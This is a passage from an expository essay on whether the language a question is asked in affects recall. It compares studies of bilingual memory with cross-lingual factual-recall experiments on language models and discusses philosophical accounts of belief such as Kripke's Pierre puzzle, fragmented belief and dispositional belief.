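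Even if the effect is real, it need not mean that people hold different moral views in each language. Costa and colleagues thought that a foreign language dulls the emotional response to the idea of pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found weaker emotions in a foreign language, but these did not explain the change in people's choices. They propose that a foreign language makes moral and social norms less accessible. Someone who fails to think of a rule against killing has not rejected it, so on this account the change is closer to a failure of recall than to a contradiction.

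Some people may misread the dilemma, missing that the man will die, and so answer a different question. In *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023) found that proficiency and comprehension mattered for the effect in Russian speakers.

People can also change their answers without changing languages. In Hu and colleagues' second experiment, participants answered each dilemma quickly and then again after taking as long as they liked, and they reversed about 6% of their decisions. A researcher who asked people about the footbridge dilemma in two languages would therefore find some conflicting answers even if language made no difference. To tell whether language was responsible, the researcher would also have to ask some participants twice in the same language.

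### How much evidence is there of conflicting beliefs?

There is very little direct evidence that bilinguals sincerely assert conflicting facts in their two languages. The clearest conflicting answer in the research discussed here is the apartment number, which the woman withdrew almost at once. The studies of attitudes and moral choices show at most that people's associations and inclinations vary with language. Most of the memory studies did not ask the same person the same question in both languages.

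Spelke and Tsivkin's students did answer the same arithmetic problems in both languages, but they chose between only two answers, so a wrong choice could have been a guess. To find conflicting beliefs, a researcher would have to let people say that they don't know, ask how sure they are, and afterwards show them the answers they gave in each language. Someone who immediately drops one of those answers, as the woman with the apartment number did, probably did not believe both.

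People can hold conflicting beliefs without noticing. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a man named Pierre who believes in French that London is pretty and in English that it is not, because he does not realize that *Londres* and London are the same city. In real life, a student might learn one death toll for a war at school in Moscow and another at college in New York, and repeat each in the language they learned it in. This seems most likely with facts that people rarely discuss in both languages, so nobody would point out the conflict. The lack of recorded cases is therefore only weak evidence that such conflicts are rare.

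## Do language models show the same pattern, and for the same reasons?

Contradictions between languages are rare in the research on bilinguals but easy to find in language models. A researcher can put the same question to a model in a dozen languages, starting afresh each time so that no answer influences the next. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025), several models correctly answered "Saudi Arabia" when asked in Arabic which country Rashed Al Shashai comes from, but failed in English, Hindi and Swahili.

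This looks like language-dependent memory, but one example could be a fluke. The same models might do worse in Arabic than in English on almost everything else, including most facts about Saudi Arabia. As with people, we need to know whether models recall a fact better in the language they learned it in, after accounting for how weak they are in some languages overall.

### Is the model simply better in English?

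Liu and colleagues studied OLMo-7B, a mostly English model with seven billion parameters. They asked it for 1,197 facts in 12 languages, with questions such as "Where is France's capital located? The answer is:". The model's training text is public, which is unusual, so they could check how often each fact appeared in it by counting the documents that mentioned both halves of the fact, such as France and Paris.

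The model recalled about 80% of the facts in English and far fewer in most other languages. Across all 12 languages, the chance of a right answer rose with the logarithm of the number of documents, so going from 10 documents to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

When OLMo recalled a fact in another language, it almost always recalled it in English too. The invented group A showed the same pattern, except that English was its weaker language, whatever the language of the lesson, and English is OLMo's stronger one. OLMo's results suggest that asking it in Turkish or Korean retrieves hardly any facts that asking in English would miss.

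However, the choice of facts made this result likely. Most of them appeared often in English documents, so the experiment had no equivalent of a lesson taught only in Spanish and could not have found a crossover pattern even if the model had one.

The correlation of 0.93 also describes groups of facts better than single ones. Liu and colleagues tried to predict from each fact's document count whether the model would recall it, using the best cutoff for each language. In English the cutoff was 108 documents, and the prediction was right for 82% of the facts. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate.

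In the other languages, the model recalled many facts that fell below the cutoff, including 209 in Arabic and 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues attribute these to carry-over from English. Many were about continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so some may have been lucky guesses. Guessing probably doesn't explain them all, because the model's representations of a question and its English translation were more similar for these facts than for the rare facts it got wrong.

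### Facts about particular countries

Aggarwal and colleagues included facts that people are likely to write about in languages other than English. They paired 13 languages with 13 countries, such as Arabic with Saudi Arabia and Swahili with Kenya, and wrote roughly 800 questions on topics such as cities, artists, politicians and festivals. The answer was always one of the 13 countries, and they asked each question in all 13 languages.

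The table shows how often five of their 14 models were wrong when the question was in the language paired with the country and when it was in one of the other 12 languages.

| Model | Errors, languages match | Errors, languages differ | Match advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.4% | 9.9% | 7.5 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.2% | 16.5% | 12.2 points |
| Phi-4-14B | 12.9% | 30.2% | 17.3 points |
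| Gemma-2-9B | 5.0% | 22.3% | 17.3 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6% | 25.8% | 21.2 points |

General weakness in a language cancels out of these differences, as it does in the two-language design. If a model is bad at Nepali, both averages rise equally, because Nepali accounts for one of the 13 matched combinations of language and country and 12 of the 156 mismatched ones, which is the same share. The same is true if the questions about Nepal are unusually hard. The models therefore have a match advantage, and it is large in the smaller models.

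The match advantage may not come entirely from memory. A model that has no information about a person's country could answer "Saudi Arabia" simply because the question is in Arabic. That would produce a match advantage, since the answer would be right for every Saudi question and wrong for the rest. Researchers could check for this by counting how many wrong answers name the country paired with the question's language.

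Multiple-choice questions about local knowledge largely avoid this problem, because the language of the question doesn't point to any one option. *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025) compared such questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests with their English translations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the original language, then in English.

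| Model | Chinese questions | Korean questions | Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7 / 61.2 | 78.1 / 67.6 | 83.8 / 77.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.7 / 52.8 | 69.6 / 62.1 | 79.9 / 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 / 59.1 | 65.5 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 75.5 |
| Mistral Small | 60.5 / 54.5 | 63.6 / 60.3 | 61.6 / 66.5 |

The first two models did better in the original language on all three sets of questions, by about 5 to 10 points. The other two did so on the Chinese and Korean sets but not on the Arabic set, where their general weakness in Arabic may have outweighed the benefit of matching the original language. Models can therefore sometimes recall facts better in a language other than English.

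This result is half of a crossover. Kang and Kim did not test whether the same models answer questions about facts from English sources better in English, which would be the other half, though it seems very likely. Machine translation may also have exaggerated the difference, since any question that Google's translator garbled would have been harder in English.

### Facts from one language's sources

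In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia to approximate Marian and Fausey's experiment with taught stories. They found articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt into German. They wrote 384 questions from these articles, translated them into the other 11 languages, and had people check the results.

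Such questions can easily come up in ordinary use. In *ECLeKTic*, a blog post about the same work, Goldman and Shaham (2025) describe a tourist in eastern Java who asks a chatbot about the Sarwadharma inscription, an ancient artifact found nearby. If most of the writing about it is in Indonesian, a tourist who asks in English is relying on the model to transfer the information between languages.

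Gemini 2.0 Pro, which had the best overall score, gave the right answer in both the source language and the language of the question 41.6% of the time. When it was right in the source language, it was also right in the language of the question 65% of the time. These figures imply that it answered about 64% of the questions correctly in their source language:

41.6/65.0 ≈ 0.64.

GPT-4o carried over 67% of the answers it got right in the source language, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried over 61%. Four small open models carried over between 17% and 40%.

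The balanced bilinguals in Marian and Fausey's experiment seem to have lost less than the models, but the comparison is biased against the models. The balanced bilinguals kept about four-fifths of their score when the languages differed, and the full group kept nearly all of it. In these human averages, facts recalled only when the languages differ offset those recalled only when the languages match, whereas the carry-over score counts only losses. Models' answers can also vary when the language stays the same, so some of the losses might have occurred anyway. A fairer test would also ask each question twice in its source language.

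Another problem makes the models look better at transferring facts between languages than they are. A fact without an Italian Wikipedia article may still appear elsewhere in Italian, and a model could have learned it there. Goldman and colleagues had to assume that such cases were uncommon.

Carry-over worked best between languages that share a script. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, it ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts asked about in Japanese to 100% for German facts asked about in Indonesian. German and Indonesian are unrelated, but both use the Latin alphabet, so many names look the same in both. This suggests that the spelling of a name is an important cue. If language worked as a general context, we would expect related languages to help each other. Similarly, Norvilas found that people recalled a word better when they saw the cue word they had studied than when they saw its translation.

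Ordinary weakness in a language also mattered. Gemini carried facts over from Hindi 79% of the time on average, but into Hindi only 60%. Matching and proficiency both seem to influence a model's answers, as they did for the invented group C.

### Single answers and open questions

The biggest mismatch between the human and model findings concerns questions with only one right answer. In people, the language of the question had almost no effect on these, though it had a large effect when there were several right answers. The model experiments described above used only questions with one right answer, and models often got these right in one language and wrong in another.

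Part of the difference comes from the questions researchers have chosen to ask. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) built the set of facts that Liu and colleagues used, and removed questions with several right answers, such as which country borders a given one. A model's answer to such a question is hard to mark when the answer list contains only one of the acceptable answers. Marian and Kaushanskaya, however, found their main result with this kind of question.

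People and models also fail differently. Most errors in Marian and Fausey's experiment were failures to answer. The models usually had to produce something, so a wrong answer could compete with the right one. For example, Wang and colleagues report that a model asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada answered "Toronto". That model had two strong candidates, only one of them correct, and a small effect of language could decide between them, as it can between Pearl Harbor and Lugouqiao.

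In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) used the closest equivalent to Marian and Kaushanskaya's open questions. They wrote 20 requests for advice on topics such as health, business and education, leaving out anything that pointed to a particular culture. Five small to medium-sized open models answered each request ten times in each of six languages: English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese.

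Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English and had another model assign each one to a culture. It assigned most of them to a culture associated with the original language. So a Hindi request for advice tended to produce an answer with Indian content, even though the request mentioned nothing Indian.

This is similar to bilinguals naming more Chinese examples when asked in Mandarin, and some of the explanations are the same. The language of the question might make certain content easier to retrieve. It might also suggest where the user lives, in which case advice about Indian banks would be a sensible reply to a Hindi question about savings. The model that sorted the answers had to choose from six cultures, so it may have assigned even culturally neutral answers to one of them, perhaps because of wording that survived translation.

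The answers also differed in quality, with another model consistently rating those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than those in English. Bias against Hindi probably doesn't fully explain its lower ratings, because the rating model scored English answers translated into Hindi higher than Hindi answers translated into English. A model could draw on the same knowledge in every language and still vary the content of its answers to suit the audience, but it is harder to explain worse advice that way.

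Nobody seems to have tested whether a model that recommends different options in Hindi and English would give the missing ones if asked, in each language, what else it would suggest. If it did, the language would have affected only which options came first.

### How large are the differences in newer models?

Most of these results come from small or older models, so it is unclear how well they apply to the best models of late 2026. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, the match advantage fell from 21 points in Llama-3-8B to 7.5 in the much larger Llama-3-70B. If that trend has continued, the language of a question should now make little difference to how well models recall widely documented facts, such as which country a well-known city is in.

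The pattern may differ for rarer facts. Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, and found that larger versions knew more facts in the source language but did not carry over a much higher share of them. Beyond 14 billion parameters, making the model five times larger raised that share by only about 7 points. Published scores for this kind of test appear to stop at models from early 2025, so the finding that a third of answers fail to carry over may not describe today's leading models.

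A newer study gives a rough upper limit for a different kind of question. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, gave six models reasoning problems in seven languages. Seven languages make 21 pairs, so 500 problems allow 10,500 comparisons. On a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in both languages, with reasoning clear enough to compare, in 8,470 of them:

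8,470/10,500 ≈ 81%.

The model was therefore right in only one of the two languages in at most 19% of comparisons, and probably in many fewer, because that 19% includes problems it got wrong in both. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, was right in both languages in 45% of comparisons. These problems require reasoning as well as recall, so the figures don't measure how often either model would fail to recall Tobias Meister.

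Even when the models gave the same answer across languages, their written reasoning often differed. They made different points, or ordered them differently, more often when the language changed than when Sun and colleagues reworded a question in English. Like the advice, this suggests that language still affects open-ended text after the differences in short answers have shrunk.

Newer models can often look up a fact as well. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and other leading models used a document in another language almost as readily as one in the language of the question, unless the two conflicted.

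### How a model reaches its answer

Researchers can observe a language model's intermediate steps in a way that psychologists can't with people. The model processes a question in layers, each of which adjusts long lists of numbers that represent the words so far. It then turns the numbers from the last layer into its next word. With a method called the logit lens, researchers apply this final step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

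Wang and colleagues examined two models layer by layer, LLaMA2-7B and the smaller BLOOM-560M. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the early layers mainly processed what kind of fact the question was about. From around the twelfth layer, the answer began to emerge in English, as "Ottawa". In the last few layers, the model switched to Chinese, and the Chinese word for Toronto overtook the Chinese word for Ottawa.

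Wang and colleagues found the same three stages on average across languages. The models represented a question and its translation very similarly in the middle layers, and the two representations began to differ again towards the final layers. The shared form doesn't have to be English. About 90% of LLaMA2's training text was in English, and English words dominated its middle layers. BLOOM's training text was more varied, and its middle layers contained a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages.

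On this account, the model often has the right answer but fails while converting it into the language of the question. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a simple formula fitted to correct answers. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. This supports the idea that the last layers cause some errors, but the replacement removed only about 15% of all errors. Either the formula was too crude to correct more of them, or many errors begin in earlier layers.

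There is good evidence that many errors begin before the model converts an English answer into the target language. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts in six languages. The model was right only 21.3% of the time. In 21.7% of the errors, the right answer appeared in English in the middle layers and was then lost. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never ranked first.

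The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they looked at different sets of errors. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain why a model that is right in English is wrong in another language, so they concentrated on facts the model could recall in English. Lu and colleagues counted every error, and their model was so small that it presumably lacked some of the facts altogether. Conversion failures should therefore make up more than a fifth of the cases in which the model is right in English and wrong in another language, though we can't tell how much more.

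Goldman and colleagues' results also suggest that larger models have more trouble retrieving a fact than converting it between languages. When they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the Wikipedia passage in its source language along with the question, it answered 94% of the questions correctly in both languages. It could evidently understand the question, find the answer in a foreign-language passage and express it in the language of the question. It struggled to retrieve the fact without the passage.

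Lu and colleagues then tried to improve retrieval without teaching the model the missing facts. They recorded the model's internal numbers while it answered questions that came with five worked examples, and averaged them over many languages and kinds of fact. They then added this average to the model's internal numbers as it answered new questions without examples. They made a similar adjustment to encourage translation. Together, the two adjustments raised accuracy by an average of 19 points.

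The model must already have contained many of the answers it had failed to give. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Tulving and Pearlstone's second test, in which students recalled more words once they saw the category names. In their terms, the information was available but had not been accessible. Some of the gain may be less interesting, because worked examples also show a model that it should give a short answer, and the average may have retained part of that instruction.

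### Does language affect the search or only the wording?

A model that retrieves an answer but fails to put it into Chinese resembles a person who remembers a detail of a story but can't think of the Turkish word for it. Language acts as a memory cue only if it influences which answer the model retrieves.

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied at what stage of processing language affects a model's recall of a fact. They took the model's internal numbers for the last word of one sentence and inserted them at the same layer while the model processed another. One sentence might be "France's capital is" and the other *La capital de Alemania es* ("Germany's capital is").

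When they did this at certain layers, the model continued the Spanish sentence with the English spelling "Berlin" rather than the Spanish *Berlín*. The inserted numbers encoded a request for a capital and an instruction to answer in English, but not yet the answer "Paris". The model then applied the request to Germany even though the country's name was in Spanish, which suggests that it represented the country in much the same way in both languages.

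Other pairs of sentences showed that the request and the language can appear at different points in a model's processing. Inserting numbers from "France's capital is" into a Spanish sentence about France's official language could make the model answer *París*, with the Spanish accent mark. At that point the numbers contained the request for a capital but no instruction to use English. In two of the three models, the request appeared first, then the language, then the answer. In the third, mT5, the request and the language seemed to appear at about the same time.

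With this order, language could act as a cue, because the model has already encoded it when the answer emerges. In Wang and colleagues' account, the answer emerges first and the language matters afterwards. Both accounts could be right about the models they studied. LLaMA2 was trained overwhelmingly on English, while Fierro and colleagues chose models designed for many languages. Fierro and colleagues also looked only at correct answers, so their results show only that language could interfere with the search for an answer.

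### What could count as context, cue and tag in a model?

For a language model, the closest equivalent to the context in which a person learns a fact is the text around that fact in the training documents, including the language of that text. But a person can learn a fact on a single occasion, whereas a model usually learns one from many documents, each of which changes its parameters slightly. The model doesn't normally store a separate record of each document that it could retrieve later.

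This makes a match advantage harder to interpret. Facts about Saudi Arabia probably appear more often in Arabic than in Swahili, so a model has had more training in producing them in Arabic. That difference could produce the advantage Aggarwal and colleagues found, even if the context of learning had no further effect. In the experiments with taught stories, people heard or read each story in only one language, so differences in practice could not explain why matching helped.

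The equivalent experiment would be to train a model on invented facts, some in Arabic and some in English, with each fact repeated equally often, and then test it on all of them in both languages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that separating the causes would require this kind of control over the training text. Even then, a fact that appeared only in Arabic would have been paired only with Arabic words, so the researchers would have to distinguish the effect of the language from the effect of familiar names and phrases.

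The idea of a cue is easier to apply, since everything in a prompt can affect what a model retrieves. Goldman and colleagues added hints to their questions for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its carry-over score was 62% without a hint and 64% when told it could use knowledge from other languages. The score rose to 70% when they named the source language, and to 76% when they also gave the title of the Wikipedia article. Some of the answers the model had missed were therefore available to it, though the hints may also have narrowed the possibilities, much as the cue "weapons" makes "bomb" a reasonable guess.

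People can sometimes make up for a missing context by imagining it, as when a diver on shore pictures the seabed. Kang and Kim tried something similar by telling models to think in a question's original language. For English versions of the Chinese questions, the instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score from 61% to 64%, still well short of the 72% it got in Chinese. It made almost no difference for GPT-4o-mini. Telling a model to think in Chinese may not change its internal processing to match, so the small gains are weak evidence about how much the right context could help.

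*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) describes the closest candidates for a language tag in a model. It identifies neurons, small units inside several models, that seem to move a sentence from a language-specific form into a shared one, and others that seem to move it back. In LLaMA3-8B, switching off 1,000 neurons of the first kind, or 0.2% of the total, made the model's representations of an English sentence and its translation much less distinctively alike.

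These neurons respond to the language the model is currently processing. A tag would have to record the language of the text from which the model learned a fact, possibly much earlier in training, and nobody in this research has found one. Gemini's responses to hints suggest that if it had such a tag, it made little use of it. If Gemini could identify which facts it had learned from German sources, a general hint that it could use other languages should have helped almost as much as a hint that named German.

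Language models have no personal memories to compare with those of bilinguals. A model asked in Russian for a childhood memory can write a convincing one, but it had no childhood during which any language was spoken.

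## Can a person whose answers vary with language still know one thing?

Suppose Irina, who speaks Russian and English, learned from her mother, in Russian, that her grandparents married in 1951. Years later, a friend asks her in English when they married. She might say 1951 after a long pause. She might say she doesn't know, and then remember once the friend mentions the wedding photograph in her hall. Or she might say 1953, although she still says 1951 whenever anyone asks in Russian.

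Most people would say that Irina knows the date if she is only slow to give it, but would hesitate if her answers conflict. Several philosophical theories could explain why, though the philosophers who proposed them were mostly thinking of people answering in one language. On the standard account, a person knows something only if it is true and they believe it with good reason. If the wedding took place in 1951, Irina cannot know that it took place in 1953. Whether she knows the right date depends largely on whether she believes it, so most of the theories are about belief.

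### Pierre in London

We usually infer what people believe from what they say. Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, identifies two principles we rely on to do this. The first, disquotation, is that a normal English speaker who, on reflection, sincerely agrees with the sentence "God exists" believes that God exists. The same holds for other sentences and other languages. The second, translation, is that if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into any other language is also true.

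Both principles seem obvious, but when applied to the case of Pierre, they imply that he holds contradictory beliefs. Pierre grows up in France, speaks only French, and says of a city he has heard about, *Londres est jolie* ("London is pretty"). By disquotation, the French sentence *Pierre croit que Londres est jolie* is true. By translation, so is the English sentence "Pierre believes that London is pretty." He then moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from neighbours who know no French. He comes to agree with the sentence "London is not pretty", so by disquotation he believes that London is not pretty. He never takes back what he said in French, because he assumes that *Londres* is some other city.

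Kripke argues against denying that Pierre has either belief. Pierre had the one he expressed in French before he moved, if anyone in France did, and he insists that he hasn't changed his mind. To show that Pierre also has the belief he expresses in English, Kripke supposes that an electric shock erased Pierre's French and everything he learned in France. Pierre would then be just like his neighbours, and we would say he believes that London is not pretty. A shock that only destroys memories can't give someone a new belief, so he must have had this one already.

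If Pierre has both beliefs, he contradicts himself, yet even a brilliant logician in his position could not find the mistake. Kripke says Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen". Pierre also can't combine his beliefs. Suppose he had said in French that if New York is pretty, so is London. His later belief that London is not pretty would then imply that New York is not pretty, but he could not draw this conclusion while he thought the French and English names for London referred to different cities.

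Kripke says he has no firm view about how to solve the puzzle. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* responds that we have no principled justification for crediting Pierre with either belief. This removes the contradiction, but Kripke had already considered this option and thought it combined the difficulties of the other two. Pierre would have lost his old belief without changing his mind, and he would lack a belief that all his neighbours have, although he talks about London exactly as they do.

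The bilinguals in the memory experiments generally knew when their words in two languages meant the same thing, so Pierre is a poor model for them. Irina also knows that her Russian and English words for her grandparents refer to the same two people, so she can translate her Russian answer at once and see that it conflicts with her English one. Pierre would not translate *Londres est jolie* as "London is pretty", and he cannot notice his conflict until he learns that the two names refer to the same city. The puzzle can also arise within one language. Someone who speaks only English might think that Cicero was bald and Tully was not, without realizing that these are two names for the same Roman.

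Disquotation, however, gives fairly clear answers about Irina. If she is slow to say 1951, she still agrees that her grandparents married then, so she believes it. If she can't recall the date in English, she presumably still believes it, because she would agree with "They married in 1951" on hearing it, which is closer to recognition than to recall. If she stands by 1951 in Russian and 1953 in English after thinking about both, she has contradictory beliefs, without Pierre's excuse. Slips such as the old apartment number don't count as beliefs, because disquotation requires people to agree on reflection.

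This test doesn't distinguish someone who can recall a date at any time from someone who can only recognize it. Kripke could reply that the principle is meant to test whether people have a belief, not how easily they can use it. But a description of a bilingual's mind should include whether their recall varies with language.

### Beliefs in fragments

Lewis recalls in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis says he believed each of the three, but not all three together, because his beliefs were in overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the direction of the street, another the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were roughly parallel.

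On this view, people believe something if it is true according to at least one of their fragments. So they can believe two things without believing what follows from combining them, because the two may be in different fragments. When Lewis noticed the conflict, his beliefs changed immediately, and he concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast-southwest.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that a single, inconsistent set of beliefs would not explain how Lewis behaves. Egan imagines that Lewis, asked which way is north, points at right angles to the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks when he is on the train. He acts on one consistent picture of the town in some situations and on a different consistent picture in others. He never acts like someone who thinks that Princeton has an impossible layout, whatever that would involve.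 Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of our beliefs to an atlas from which we choose a map, rather than a single map that we always use.

If Irina gives conflicting dates, she may use one map in Russian, with 1951 on it, and another in English, with 1953 on it. By Lewis's rule, she believes that her grandparents married in 1951 and also believes that they married in 1953, but she doesn't believe that they married in both years. A single map that she takes longer to find in English would be enough to explain her slow answer.

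Egan illustrates a missing answer with a woman named Lucille, who says she doesn't know the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but, when asked whether it was Gretl, says "Yes, of course." A single level of confidence can't explain both replies. If Lucille is sure that the name is Gretl, she should be able to answer the open question, and if she isn't sure, she should hesitate over the yes-or-no question. Egan proposes that one of her fragments contains the name and another doesn't, and that the two questions make her use different fragments.

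The same explanation applies to Irina when she can't recall the date in English. But Lucille's answers vary even though both questions are in English, so needing the right cue is no reason to think that someone has a separate set of beliefs for each language. Irina might have just as much trouble if a stranger unexpectedly asked her in Russian.

A list of someone's fragments also leaves out when they use each one. Suppose Irina has a sister who says 1953 in Russian and 1951 in English. The sisters have the same two fragments, but in either language they would answer questions about the wedding differently. Egan accepts that a description of fragmented beliefs has to include the circumstances in which each fragment guides behaviour. Even that may not be enough, because people can use two fragments at once. He adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a chess player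 makes excellent moves while giving his friends terrible advice. A bilingual might likewise make small talk in English while adding up a bill in Russian, so recording which language someone is speaking is not enough.

### Which information is accessible for which task?

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) compare an ordinary phone book, which lists names alphabetically, with one that lists the same entries by number. The two books contain the same information, but only the second lets someone quickly find whose number is 545-3899.

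Human memory can be similarly one-sided. Elga and Rayo describe a man named Jack who can't say who lives in apartment 23-H. But when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. To explain this, we have to say which information he can use for which task, as Elga and Rayo do with what they call an access table. It isn't enough to say that he believes she lives there, or that he doesn't.

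The table below applies their method to Irina when she can't recall the date in English.

| Situation | What she can use about the wedding date |
|---|---|
| A friend asks in Russian when her grandparents married | They married in 1951 |
| A friend asks in English | Nothing |
| The friend asks in English and mentions the wedding photograph | They married in 1951 |
| The friend asks her to say the date in Russian and translate it | They married in 1951 |

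The last two rows show that she still remembers the date and can express it in English, so in the second row she is having trouble recalling it. She differs most from Pierre in the last row, since he would not turn his French opinion of *Londres* into an English opinion of London. If she could not translate the date, she might have forgotten the English number words, and her silence would be weak evidence about her memory.

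If she instead gave conflicting answers, the first row would contain 1951 and the second 1953. Her sister's table would have the two dates in reverse order, so the women's tables would differ even though both women give conflicting dates.

Slow answers are harder to fit into a table. Elga and Rayo call information accessible only if it is immediately available, so if Irina took ten seconds to answer in English, the second row would be as empty as if she had never answered. A table could have separate rows for immediate answers and answers after ten seconds, but someone would have to decide how much time to allow.

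Egan, Elga and Rayo all discuss a more serious objection to adding rows. If we can add a row whenever someone's behaviour changes, we can make a table for any behaviour, and it will only restate what the person does. Saying that Irina can't recall the date when asked in English does not explain why she said she didn't know.

Elga and Rayo reply that the rows must be broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description while accounting for as much of the person's behaviour as possible. For a bilingual, one row for "asked in English" might cover hundreds of facts learned in Russian and would let us predict answers the person hasn't given yet, whereas a row that covers only the wedding date would let us predict very little.

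This is a good reply, but it requires evidence for dividing someone's beliefs by language, and the experiments on facts offer only modest support. Marian and Kaushanskaya found that matching the languages made little difference to accuracy on questions with one right answer. So for most people and most facts, a table with one row for each language would have much the same contents in both rows.

Elga and Rayo also leave open what causes the differences between rows. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an approach that explains limited access by how the mind processes its representations. On that approach, Irina could have a single record of the date, and the English question might start a search that ends before finding it. Her access table would be the same under either explanation.

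### Between believing and not believing

To decide whether someone believes something, Elga and Rayo prefer to ask whether that person is disposed to act and react enough like someone who believes it, an idea they take from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. They don't think that people believe everything that appears in any row of their tables.

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), Schwitzgebel uses the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. People who believe this tend to say so when asked, look in the fridge when they want a beer, and feel surprised if they find none. None of these tendencies is essential. The more of them people have, and the more central those tendencies are, the more accurate it is to say they have the belief. People who have only some of them may be in between believing and not believing.

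One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a student of Spanish named Ellen. She says confidently that all Spanish nouns ending in *a* are feminine, but when she speaks Spanish, she correctly treats *anarquista* ("anarchist") as masculine if the anarchist is a man. She feels no doubt when she states the rule or when she breaks it, so it would be wrong to say that she is 60% sure of it. He thinks that once we have described what she is disposed to say, do and feel, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

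He also allows for excuses. If someone believes there is beer in the fridge but doesn't understand a question about it in a foreign language, their silence does not count against the belief. The same would apply if Irina recalled the date but couldn't find the English words for it.

If she is just slow in English, she has nearly all the usual tendencies of someone who believes that her grandparents married in 1951, so she would count as believing it on Schwitzgebel's account. If she needs a hint, she is like Schwitzgebel himself, who can recognize the last names of many college acquaintances but not recall them. In that case, whether we should say that she believes the date may depend on why we want to know. For a Russian-speaking relative planning an anniversary party, she does believe it, but for a friend who needs an unprompted answer in English, it may be more useful to say that she doesn't.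 If she gives conflicting dates, she is like Ellen, and it would be misleading to say simply that she believes one date or the other.

Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argues against Schwitzgebel's account. Moore explains that Schwitzgebel calls it superficial because it identifies belief with observable patterns, whereas deep accounts identify belief with whatever causes those patterns. A defender of a deep account might point to two bilinguals who answer every question identically, but one has stored a date once and the other has stored it separately in each language. Schwitzgebel would describe their beliefs in the same way, even though they seem to hold the information differently.

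The best reply is that a difference in storage will usually affect some tendency eventually. Suppose both bilinguals learn in English that the date is wrong. The first will change her answer in both languages, but the second may go on giving the old date in Russian. Their tendencies therefore differed all along, although nobody had tested them. If the difference never affected anything they said, did or felt, it would be hard to see why it should matter to what they believe. Schwitzgebel also doesn't discourage anyone from investigating causes, but only denies that we need to find them before we can say what someone believes.

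### The hesitant examinee

The theories so far have mostly assumed that people know something only if they believe it. Colin Radford challenged this in 1966 with the case of Jean, a student who is sure he knows no English history. When someone asks Jean for the dates of certain events, he feels he is guessing, but he gets many of them right, including the death of Queen Elizabeth in 1603, and is surprised to find that he knows some history after all (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2011, *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*). Radford thought Jean had known the date without believing it.

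The philosopher David Armstrong objected that the case was too unclear to test a theory with. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel therefore asked people on a university campus about similar cases. One was about Kate, who has studied the date of Elizabeth's death but panics in an exam and writes "1603" as what she takes to be a guess. Thirty people said whether she knew the date, and another thirty said whether she believed it. The results were 87% for knowing and 37% for believing. If the two groups were alike, at least half of people would say that Kate knew the date but did not believe it:

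87% − 37% = 50%.

In another version, Kate wrote the wrong year, and only 27% said she believed it. So people were not avoiding the word "believe" just because "know" was more accurate.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowing something is a capacity and believing it is a tendency. A juggler can know how to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. In the same way, Kate can know the date because she can produce it, even if she does not reliably think or act as if it were correct.

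The strongest objection comes from Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*. They distinguish consciously endorsing a thought from having the information available to one's mind, and argue that knowledge requires only the second kind of belief. Kate has this kind, but panic masks it, much as careful packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. When Rose and Schaffer repeated the surveys in a way that brought out this meaning of "believe", the result reversed, and people's judgments fit the view that knowledge requires belief.

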